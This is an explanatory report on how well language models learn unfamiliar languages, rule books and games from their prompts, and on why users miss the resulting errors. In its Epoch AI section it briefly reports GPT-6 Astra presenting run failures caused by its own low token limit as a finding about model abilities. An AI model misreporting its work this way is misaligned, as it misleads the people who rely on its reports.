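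Chain-of-thought demonstrations tended to improve question formation only for queries similar to the demonstrations. In a second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, demonstrations with reasoning steps written as code did not change accuracy on similar queries but lowered it on dissimilar ones. Testing the prompt only on similar queries would miss this drop in accuracy.

In ordinary text classification, adding demonstrations can lower accuracy. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* examined prompts whose demonstrations and queries differed in subject area or dialect, or whose queries were adversarial. Accuracy was significantly lower than with matching demonstrations, and it fell further with more demonstrations. Across six families of open models, zero-shot prompts that described the target texts eliminated this difference.

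This seems to contradict de Wynter's finding that more demonstrations help. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can already do common kinds of text classification, so demonstrations from the wrong domain mostly mislead it. In de Wynter's tasks, the demonstrations were often the main source of information about the rule. The company employee's case falls between these two. In July, it may help to say in the prompt that the tickets now come from hotels and concern cooling, but the employee can't drop the demonstrations unless the prompt explains the codes.

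Unsuitable demonstrations also lowered scores in the early study by Min and colleagues. Replacing the demonstrations' inputs with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, often more than randomising the labels did.

Models can also learn a misleading pattern from demonstrations that otherwise look suitable. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Debatable*, Schoch and Ji (2025) describe experiments in which models relied on symbols, writing style or text length. If every R2 ticket in the prompt happened to be long, a model might start giving R2 to long tickets. The order of demonstrations can matter too, and an order that works for one model may not work for another. In one experiment, 9 of 30 sets of four demonstrations did worse than a random baseline even in their best order. De Wynter found that order made little difference once there were many demonstrations.

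### Would reasoning models do better?

De Wynter left out reasoning models because users can't control the models' intermediate steps. De Wynter conjectures that these models would score higher but would still struggle with complex tasks, perform unevenly across similar tasks and lose accuracy when queries differ from the demonstrations.

Reasoning models should score higher because they can write down a possible rule, check it against each demonstration and try another if it fails. This should work well for rules that are easy to state, such as whether a string has an even number of zeros, but help less with someone's writing style, which is hard to put into words. Newer models can infer some simple rules from examples, as the best ones did in Ozelim and Zenil's test with short programs.

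In the ticket desk example, a model that checked "sort by subject" against all six demonstrations would detect that the stale temperature ticket doesn't fit, but it would still have to produce a rule that fits all six. Both "Send a technician if a sensor may be broken" and "R2 for anything wrong with a reading or a noise" would work, and six tickets are too few to tell which the company uses.

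## Can a large model learn a new language, rule book or game from its prompt?

The strongest large models can handle an unfamiliar language or game well if they can try things out and see the results, but they are much less reliable when they have to get everything right in one reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 79 of 80 problems in an obscure programming language when it could run its code and write helper programs, but only 2 when it had to answer straight from the documentation. In the best published results on newly written manuals and rule books, models still meet every requirement in fewer than 30% of tasks.

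A manual states its rules, so a model doesn't have to infer them from labelled examples. The model still has to find the rules that apply, combine them and avoid falling back on patterns from its training.

### Obscure programming languages

Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested five models on esoteric programming languages, which are deliberately odd and have almost no practical use:

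- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in any of four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda programs do everything by applying functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play.

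These languages are presumably rare in training data, because the code-sharing site GitHub has 340 to over 60,000 times fewer public projects tagged with them than with Python.

The 80 problems ranged from adding two numbers to standard exercises for computer science students, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A program had to give the right output on six tests to count as a solution. The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. With the full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages.

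Adding three demonstrations, each a complete working program, raised scores by 0.8 percentage points, though this figure seems to compare only the best score in each language. The average gain across all five models was about 0.3 points. The best result was 11.2%, when GPT-5.4 wrote Befunge-98 and could revise each program up to five times after seeing what the program did. No model solved a problem outside the 20 easiest.

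Demonstrations can help more when an unfamiliar language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which in-context learning raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

GPT-5.4 failed in different ways in different languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs broke the rules of the language and would not start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, which have somewhat more public code than Unlambda and Shakespeare, most programs started, but many then did the wrong thing. A user is more likely to miss a wrong number in a program's output than a program that doesn't start.

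The drop from 100% to 11% can't all be due to rarity, because these languages are also hard by design. The most direct way to print the letter A in Brainfuck is to add 1 to a memory cell 65 times, since 65 is the computer's code for A, and then print the cell. Even people who know Brainfuck well would find it much slower to write than Python. Sharma and Chopra count this difficulty as part of what makes the languages unfamiliar, so their comparison doesn't separate difficulty from rarity.

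### Programs that write programs

Three months after the first version of that study, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the same problems to coding agents. An agent is a model that works in many steps and can take actions such as editing files and running programs. The agents could run their code any number of times, keep files from one problem to the next and submit up to three solutions per problem. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow.

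The table compares the agents' average scores in the four remaining languages with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test that uses real Python projects:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
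| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

Agents that scored within 7 points of each other on familiar work were up to 88 points apart on unfamiliar work. Someone who chose Kimi K2.5 over GPT-5.4 because it was almost as good at Python would have found it much worse at Befunge-98.

The two strongest agents often wrote a Python program, called a generator, that output the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 program they needed, instead of writing in the esoteric language directly. For example, the Python expression `"+" * 65 + "."` produces the 65 plus signs and the full stop that Brainfuck requires to print the letter A. The agents' own generators were much more elaborate, with named memory cells and reusable pieces for arithmetic. Nothing in the prompt suggested this method. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the tests. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character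 output passed.

When Sharma and colleagues banned generators, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27 solved problems in Brainfuck, and GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. The ban made little difference in Whitespace and Shakespeare, where the researchers report that the agents already did not use generators. But according to the paper's appendix, Whitespace programs have to come from a script because ordinary editing tools corrupt them, so it is unclear what the ban meant for that language.

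Putting the two studies together gives a rough idea of how much each kind of help was worth to GPT-5.4:

| What GPT-5.4 could use | Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and three demonstrations | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of feedback | 5 |
| Files and an interpreter, but no generators | 29 |
| Files, an interpreter and generators | 79 |

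The studies also used different prompts and allowed different numbers of attempts, so the differences between rows are only approximate. Even so, generators can't explain the whole improvement, because GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems without them. Being able to experiment freely and reuse earlier work probably explains much of the rest.

### Did the agents learn the language?

A generator only works if whoever writes it knows what every command does, so the agents must have known the rules of Brainfuck. They had trouble applying those rules by hand over thousands of characters, where one misplaced symbol can ruin the program. Nearly all human programmers avoid the same trouble with machine code by writing in a more convenient language and letting another program translate it, so it would be odd to fault the agents for doing the same.

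But the model relied mostly on its skill in familiar languages. Opus 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems with generators in Python, 63 with JavaScript and 55 with Rust. Without any of these, it solved 27. This looks more like translating the task into familiar terms than becoming fluent in new ones. Translation is also unusually easy here, since Brainfuck has only eight commands, each with an exact meaning. A human language has thousands of words and many irregular rules, so a short program couldn't translate it in the same way.

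The agents may have learned the rules in training rather than during the test. All four languages are public, and the training data of the strongest models are secret. Sharma and colleagues therefore claim only that the languages were much rarer in training than mainstream ones, not that they were absent.

Writing a generator resembles Tong and colleagues' method of splitting a task into familiar steps, except that GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 came up with the plan themselves. Weaker agents did not benefit much from being told the plan. The researchers gave three of them written advice based mainly on Opus 4.6's work, and then also a small library of Python code for building generators:

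| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The library contained no solutions to the problems. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini apparently couldn't build the tools the plan required, but could use them once they had them. Haiku 4.5 couldn't do either.

Whether translation counts as learning matters little to most users as long as the program works, but they need a way to check that it does. Someone who pastes the documentation of an in-house language into a chat window and copies out the first answer is in roughly the same position as the models in EsoLang-Bench. A chatbot that can run Python partly solves this problem, but it can't test code in the company's language unless someone gives it the interpreter.

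### Newly written rule books

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test called CL-bench from 500 documents, including the laws of a fictional country, the manual of an invented drone system and tables of experimental data. Experts invented some of the content, altered real material, or used sources too new or obscure to be well represented in training data. They then wrote 1,899 tasks that depend on having the documents in the prompt. When the researchers gave a model the tasks without the documents, it solved fewer than 1%.

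With the documents, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

The models get more right than these scores suggest, because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a checklist, which averages about 17 items. A model that met each requirement 95% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 42% of tasks with 17 requirements (0.95¹⁷).

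*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but solved 22.6% of the tasks. It failed 281 tasks by a single requirement. Counting those as solved would raise the share of tasks solved to about 37%.

In these near misses, three quarters of the missed requirements were local rules about how to answer rather than facts. For instance, a document might require the answer to include the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if an event number is missing from a log. A model may notice the missing number but leave out the phrase. The user's question usually gives no hint of such rules, but nearly all of them can be found in the document.

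These errors are substantive. In one task, a user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods by drone and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contained no such command. That refusal might well have led a reader to trust the rest of the answer, but the alternative Gemini wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance and did not specify which drone to send or where to send it.

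Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods for finding information in documents or checking answers, and none raised GPT-5.1's score by more than one point. They had more success with a procedure in four steps:

1. The model lists the rules that its answer must follow.
2. It writes an answer with the list in view.
3. It checks the answer against the list.
4. It corrects any violations.

Telling the models to list the local rules raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3%. When checked against the hidden checklists, GPT-5.1's lists covered 94% of the local rules, so the model could find nearly all the rules when told to look for them. Finding them was only part of the problem, because it still failed 72% of the tasks.

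### Applying rules and discovering them

Models did worse on CL-bench when the document didn't state the rule. Dou and colleagues report an average of 11.8% in the category where models had to work out laws from data or reason about a simulated environment, about 6 points lower than in the other categories. Results also varied by type of rule, with every model solving more than 29% of the tasks on legal and regulatory rules but most solving less than 15% of those on invented mathematical systems. An invented regulation probably works much like a real one, which would make it a new example of a familiar kind of rule.

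*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) shows more precisely what can go wrong when a prompt only implies a structure. The researchers arranged unrelated words in a hidden line or grid. The prompt showed which words were neighbours, then gave examples of a rule such as "move two places along".

Suppose the hidden line is lamp, goat, chair, river, stamp. The prompt contains pairs of neighbours in random order, such as "chair goat" and "river chair". The demonstrations are "lamp → chair" and "chair → stamp", and the query is "goat". To infer the answer, "river", the model must work out the order of the line.

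The researchers first looked inside four small open-weight models. As the prompt got longer, the models represented neighbouring words with more similar numbers, so they had in some sense formed a map. But they rarely managed to use it, and at best got about 40% right, on a grid of 16 words. When the prompt stated every word's position outright, some of the models got over 75% right.

The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt gave the positions, so their difficulty was with reconstructing the grid, not with applying the rule. OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, which may do better.

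This is a reason for the heat-pump company to write down what its codes mean instead of pasting in more coded tickets. The model may be unable to apply the rule to the next ticket, even if the tickets contain enough information to work it out and the model encodes some of that information.

### Are newer models better at learning from documents?

Published scores on CL-bench have risen only slowly. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (September 2026), the AllSpark Team reports 27.6% for Hy4-preview, 27.0% for Kimi K3 and 23.9% for Qwen3.8. *Ask Before You Answer* (October 2026) still gives the best reported result as 28.1%, which GPT-5.1 reached with the four-step procedure. None of these figures is for GPT-6 Astra or the other strongest models of late 2026, so the true best score is probably higher.

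The AllSpark Team also showed that models can be trained to learn better from documents. Ordinary public documents are not ideal for this training, because a model may answer from memory. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without being given the text. After the team rewrote the standard, the model's score fell to almost zero.

The team therefore took 3,515 public documents, changed their names and numbers, and reordered their lists. Other models then wrote questions and answers, and the team kept only the questions that a model could answer with the document but not without it. Training on about 10,000 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the CL-bench score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 13.7% to 24.6%. The new score is slightly higher than that of Qwen3.8, which has almost 70 times as many parameters.

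This suggests that low scores partly reflect a lack of relevant training, and that developers could raise them with fairly few resources. However, the team chose documents to match 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, so some of the gain may come from training for this particular test. On CL-bench Life, a companion test based on everyday material, the same model improved less, from 8.4% to 13.8%.

The result also adds to the evidence that in-context learning depends on training data. How well a model uses an entirely new document depends on whether its training included similar exercises.

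### Learning a board game by playing it

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, models try to learn a complicated game the way people usually do, by reading the rules once and learning the rest as they play. The models get the full rulebook and a directory for notes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, chose Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness, because it is fairly obscure and models are unlikely to have memorised it.

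A model plays the first five in-game days ten times. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it meets in the better of its last two games. It can carry lessons from one game to the next only in its notes and in summaries of earlier play, so any improvement is a form of in-context learning.

In Epoch AI's early experiments, models' scores stayed roughly flat as they played more games, and were well below those of an expert human player. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the top human. The human scores come from 13 people with varying experience of the game, who played under similar conditions.

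A strong model might score well without learning from practice, so Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score in a separate run of two. In July 2026 the difference was zero or negative for the models tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 5 more objectives with ten games than with two, though only in one experimental setting. Other leading models gained 2 or 3. Earlier experiments had found little further benefit from playing 18 games instead of ten.

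GPT-6 Astra's rise was partly due to one card, which lets a player avoid much of the planning the game normally requires. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from games without it. Discovering the trick was arguably good learning too, but it is weaker evidence of whether a model can master a whole game.

The benchmark may understate what models can learn. Generality Labs, which audited it for Epoch AI, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Generality Labs suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether models do this by themselves.

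### Which set-ups have closed the gap?

In small, exact languages, the best agents with an interpreter now do almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. Cheaper agents still do much worse on unfamiliar tasks, and more feedback doesn't necessarily help them. When Sharma and colleagues let agents run their code more often, Opus 4.6 improved on every kind of problem they tried, while Haiku 4.5 solved very few problems even with unlimited runs.

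Models have quickly become better at learning a game through practice since the summer of 2026, but the evidence comes from a single game. Progress is harder to judge for manuals and rule books, where a model gets no feedback and has to answer in one go. Models now get most details right, which is often enough for a first draft that an expert will check, but not for a drone delivery in which every step has to be correct.

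The company could make its ticket desk more like the successful set-ups by using old tickets with known codes in place of the interpreter. An agent could test its rule on a few hundred of them and revise it. None of these studies tested this approach on a task like ticket sorting, where the rule depends on judgement and some of the old codes may be wrong. But it seems much more promising than a chat window with six tickets, where the model cannot find out that the tank ticket should have been R2.

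## Why do users rely on in-context learning for unfamiliar tasks, and why do they miss the errors?

People use in-context learning for unfamiliar tasks mainly because it takes little effort and often works, and because they can't tell which tasks are unfamiliar to the model. They miss the errors because a wrong answer usually looks like a right one, models seldom decline to answer, and good results on familiar cases make failures on the rest easy to overlook. Most of the experiments on this used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make fewer errors, but it isn't clear that the remaining errors are easier to spot.

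### A cheap tool for almost everything

The heat-pump company could automate its ticket desk by paying a developer to write a sorting program or by fine-tuning a model on thousands of coded tickets. Or an employee could paste six coded tickets into a chat window, which takes a few minutes, needs no technical skill and produces a code for every new ticket. It makes sense to try this first, even though it may well fail, as long as someone notices when it does.

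According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), some applications need only instructions or examples, while others need fine-tuning, new data or substantial engineering. The employee can't tell from the chat window whether the ticket desk needs more than instructions or examples.

Developers also sell their models as general-purpose tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page introducing that model, recommends it for filling out forms, updating customer records, organising calendars, doing online research, analysing scientific data and building websites. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, so it doesn't hide that the model can fail. But a company can't tell from one overall score whether the model will sort its tickets well.

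Users tend to judge how unusual a task is by their own experience, which can mislead them in both directions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a task new to the user may closely resemble material from pretraining. The more dangerous mistake is to assume that a task familiar to the user is also common in the training data. The employee applies the private code every day, so it feels routine, but hardly any text outside the company uses it. A sonnet about a heat pump would probably seem stranger to the employee, although the training data contain plenty of sonnets.

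### What people infer from a right answer

Nobody can try a model on every task, so users generalise from the tasks they have tried. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) used an online survey to study how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and gave a new estimate. The 18,972 responses covered questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, chemistry and logic.

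When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. To predict when they would, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey responses. BERT predicted, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry would affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom would not affect expectations about arithmetic. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's estimates more often than right ones, 46% of the time compared with 32%.

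One correct answer is a less reliable guide to what else a model can do than it is for a person, because a model's abilities don't always go together in the same way. Llama 2 70B correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed a basic arithmetic question. It kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

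GPT-4's results on ciphers would have misled users in the same way. Someone who can decode a cipher that shifts each letter by 3 places can also decode one that shifts each letter by 2, but GPT-4 could usually decode only the first.

Because of such mistaken expectations, a better model can do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, uses it only for that and gets no wrong answers. But the user wrongly concludes that the second model can do all of mathematics. If the user's questions are split equally between the three subjects, a third of the second model's answers will be wrong, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

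To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards confidence in answers that are right and doubt about answers that are wrong. For a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, the score gives wrong answers 99 times as much weight as right ones. These are the results for three of the models:

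| Model | User needs to be 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models in the first column and worst in the last. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences, because people become too confident in them. But the differences in the last column are small, and some may be due to chance, since the researchers sampled only 500 pairs of questions.

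It seems more important that all the scores in the last column are low. With so much weight on wrong answers, a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given a model roughly a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. That chance was about the same for weak and strong models.

The survey asked about a hypothetical model and showed only one earlier answer. Real users see many answers from the same model and may learn its weaknesses. Vafa and colleagues also expect that how people generalise could change as they understand models better.

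Even success on the same task can mislead a user who has tried it only once. *Beyond accuracy* reports a study that tested twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessments. Several made no errors when they completed the task, but failed completely on at least one run.

### Wrong answers in the right format

An employee who expects too much of the model may miss its mistakes even when reading the answers, because many errors are hard to see. For example, GPT-4 has produced fluent but wrong solutions to ciphers, and a wrong ticket code is easy to miss because it is still one of the company's three codes.

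*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) tested how well people catch such errors in additions, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical tasks such as changing the times in a conference schedule. Participants saw a model's output and said whether it was correct, incorrect, or they were unsure.

Participants rarely accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems and many anagrams. On the other tasks, they failed to catch errors reliably at almost every level of difficulty. They could often tell that a question was hard but still accepted wrong answers to it.

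This is likely because some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone can confirm that "ngiotuq" is an anagram of "quoting" by comparing the letters. But to check an answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain, a person has to already know the city or look it up.

Most participants were not experts, so specialists would presumably catch more errors. An employee who knows the company's rule would recognise T1 as the wrong code for the tank ticket, but only after reading the ticket and deciding on the code themselves, which is the work the model was supposed to save them.

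### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

A model could warn users by declining to answer. To see how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (the research project BigScience) families. They sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which includes refusals and text that doesn't answer the question.

Larger models with more training in following instructions gave more correct answers. They also gave far fewer avoidant ones, and GPT-4 gave almost none. Many of the avoidant answers had turned into incorrect ones. With made-up numbers, the change might look like this for 100 questions:

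| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Newer model | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The newer model is clearly more accurate, but a user who trusts every response that looks like an answer will accept 20 wrong ones instead of 10.

Much of the older models' avoidance consisted of text that made no sense as an answer, rather than admissions of ignorance, but it at least showed users that something had gone wrong. Some newer models more often gave replies such as "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues welcome this change, but it was too inconsistent to make up for the overall fall in avoidance. They suggest that developers caused the fall by training models to look helpful and penalising hedged answers.

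Models also didn't generally decline to answer more often as questions became harder. They made more errors on questions that people considered hard, so users' sense of difficulty was somewhat useful. But even on the easiest questions, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy.

Users' sense of how difficult a task is may not help them at all in anticipating errors on rare tasks. Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order or decoding a cipher with a shift of 2 doesn't look much harder than the more common versions of those tasks, so users have little reason to be more careful.

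All of these models came out between 2020 and 2023, and none were reasoning models or used external tools. In a later document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problems persisted in these models, but not how common they were. The strongest models of late 2026 are much more capable and may also be better at declining, but the older results can't establish whether this holds for tasks far from their training data.

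Few-shot prompts may discourage models from declining to answer. All six demonstrations in the ticket desk example have a code and none is marked "unsure", so the most likely continuation is another code.

### Confidence that users can't see

A model's internal probabilities often contain some information about whether its answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. They showed people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

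One way to compare the two is to pick a correct and an incorrect answer at random and see how often the correct one has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

People were therefore only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy.

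Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second experiment with 179 participants, people were about as good at telling them apart with a long explanation as with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". This matters because chatbots can easily add a paragraph of reasons to any answer.

People responded sensibly to wording that expressed doubt. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between correct and incorrect answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they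 were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

People probably overestimate models less in ordinary use than they did in the study. The researchers included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who had used these models for everyday questions would have expected them to do better. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, but their lack of expertise probably explains part of it.

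It is also unclear how far users can trust a model's confidence on unfamiliar tasks. Steyvers and colleagues used quiz questions, which are a common kind of text, and didn't test how confidence changes as a user adds demonstrations. In theory, a model whose training never included the right rule can stay 90% confident while getting half its answers wrong. The experiments with reversed sentiment labels are more encouraging, because the models were much less certain when the labels contradicted their training.

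The ticket desk may be a worse case than reversed labels, because five of its six demonstrations fit the familiar rule of sorting by subject. If the employee adds ten more tickets that also fit it, the model has more evidence for its mistaken reading and may become more confident in it. Extra demonstrations would then make calibration worse, unless they included more tickets like the one about the stale temperature.

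### How averages hide the errors

Suppose 95% of the company's tickets are of a familiar kind, and the model gives 98% of them the right code. It gets only 50% of the remaining tickets right. Its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 50% = 95.6%.

If the model did equally well on all tickets, the figure would be 98%. Few managers would worry about a difference of 2.4 percentage points, but the errors are very unevenly distributed:

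| Kind of ticket | Number | Wrong codes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 950 | 19 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 44 |

More than half the errors come from unfamiliar tickets, which are one in twenty of the total. An employee who checked 20 random tickets would see one unfamiliar ticket on average, and the model would have an even chance of getting it right.

The average also depends on the mix of tickets. If the company takes on hotels and the share of unfamiliar tickets rises from 5% to 40%, overall accuracy drops from last winter's 95.6% to 78.8%, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. A manager who relied on the earlier figure would not expect the drop.

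Benchmark averages can hide weaknesses in a similar way. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored higher, 167 to 164. A company that chose a model for programming by its overall score could have picked the weaker one.

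### Leading models on one organisation's own work

Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's real work, which is closer to what most users want to know. The first round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the October results, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

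A second round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason for these results, because the tasks also require judgement and many steps of work. The leading models' training data are secret, so outsiders can't check whether the tasks were unfamiliar to them. The tasks also come from a single organisation, and models could do better or worse elsewhere. The results mainly show that a model can lead a general index and still fall short on a particular job.

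In the October round, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones, which included picking up patterns from examples. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while one of the group's designers made a simple one. A designer would notice the clutter at once, but someone without design skills might have published the chart.

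Another mistake was harder to see. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

### Cases from real use

The token limit was a mistake in a test, and Hong and colleagues caught it. It is hard to find well-documented cases from real use in which an unfamiliar task clearly caused errors that nobody noticed at the time.

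This is partly because errors that stay hidden don't get reported. Even when a user finds one, its cause is hard to establish. They would need to know that the task was rare in the training data, which they can't check for most models. They would also have to rule out a vague prompt, a hard task, and ordinary variation between runs. If the company discovered in autumn that dozens of sensor faults had received T1, it could reasonably blame the model, its own six demonstrations, or the lack of a written rule.

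The lack of clear cases is therefore weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Clear cases would be scarce if such errors were rare, but also if people rarely traced them to their cause.

### Do users learn where models fail?

One objection is that users don't need to know anything about training data because they quickly learn from experience what a model can't do. Some evidence supports this. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody used early language models for addition because they were so bad at it. The survey by Vafa and colleagues also suggests that people pay more attention to a model's wrong answers than to its right ones.

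Epoch AI's staff have learned from experience in this way. In February, one of its researchers tried to automate his own job, and the models failed at every task. By October, the group found that Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so it dropped that task from the test and now partly automates its chart-making. But the staff learned this by grading the models' work against a standard they knew well, which most users don't do.

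Users can learn from experience only if they find out about the errors. If a program won't run, the user knows within seconds. If the tank ticket gets the code T1, an employee advises the customer to reinstall the app, and the customer writes again a week later. That message arrives as a new ticket, perhaps for a different employee. Unless someone compares the two tickets, nobody learns that the first code was wrong.

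As models improve, their remaining weaknesses may also become harder for users to learn. In the review *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who had used the model before its release, writes that the gaps in its abilities are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. A few years ago, "check its arithmetic" was useful advice, but it is harder to write a short rule for catching a model that misses what a set of examples has in common.

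What users learn about a model can also go out of date. Epoch AI's October results were for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and by mid-November it was grading their successors. New models tend to be better, which usually helps users, but someone who has learned which tickets one model gets wrong can't assume the next will get the same ones wrong.

Users probably learn quickly when they can see the result of each answer, as with a program or a spreadsheet formula. On the ticket desk, they would learn much more if technicians recorded what they found at each house and someone compared those records with the codes. Even this comparison would miss the tank ticket, because no technician visits a house when the ticket is coded T1.

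## What are users told about training data, and would fuller disclosure help?

Leading developers describe their training data too generally for a user to tell whether a given task is well covered. New laws in the European Union and California have produced longer descriptions, but hardly any of the added detail helps users judge this. Publishing all the data would help researchers a great deal, but it would be less useful to someone with a single task in mind, because searching the data can show how often a word appears but not how often a task does.

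### A sentence or two in the system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, mostly about the model's abilities and risks. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the training data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", along with synthetic data (text that AI models generated) and other datasets, some private. This description would fit almost any large model. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), the think tank Open Future criticised OpenAI's GPT-5 card and Google's Gemini 3 card for being similarly brief.

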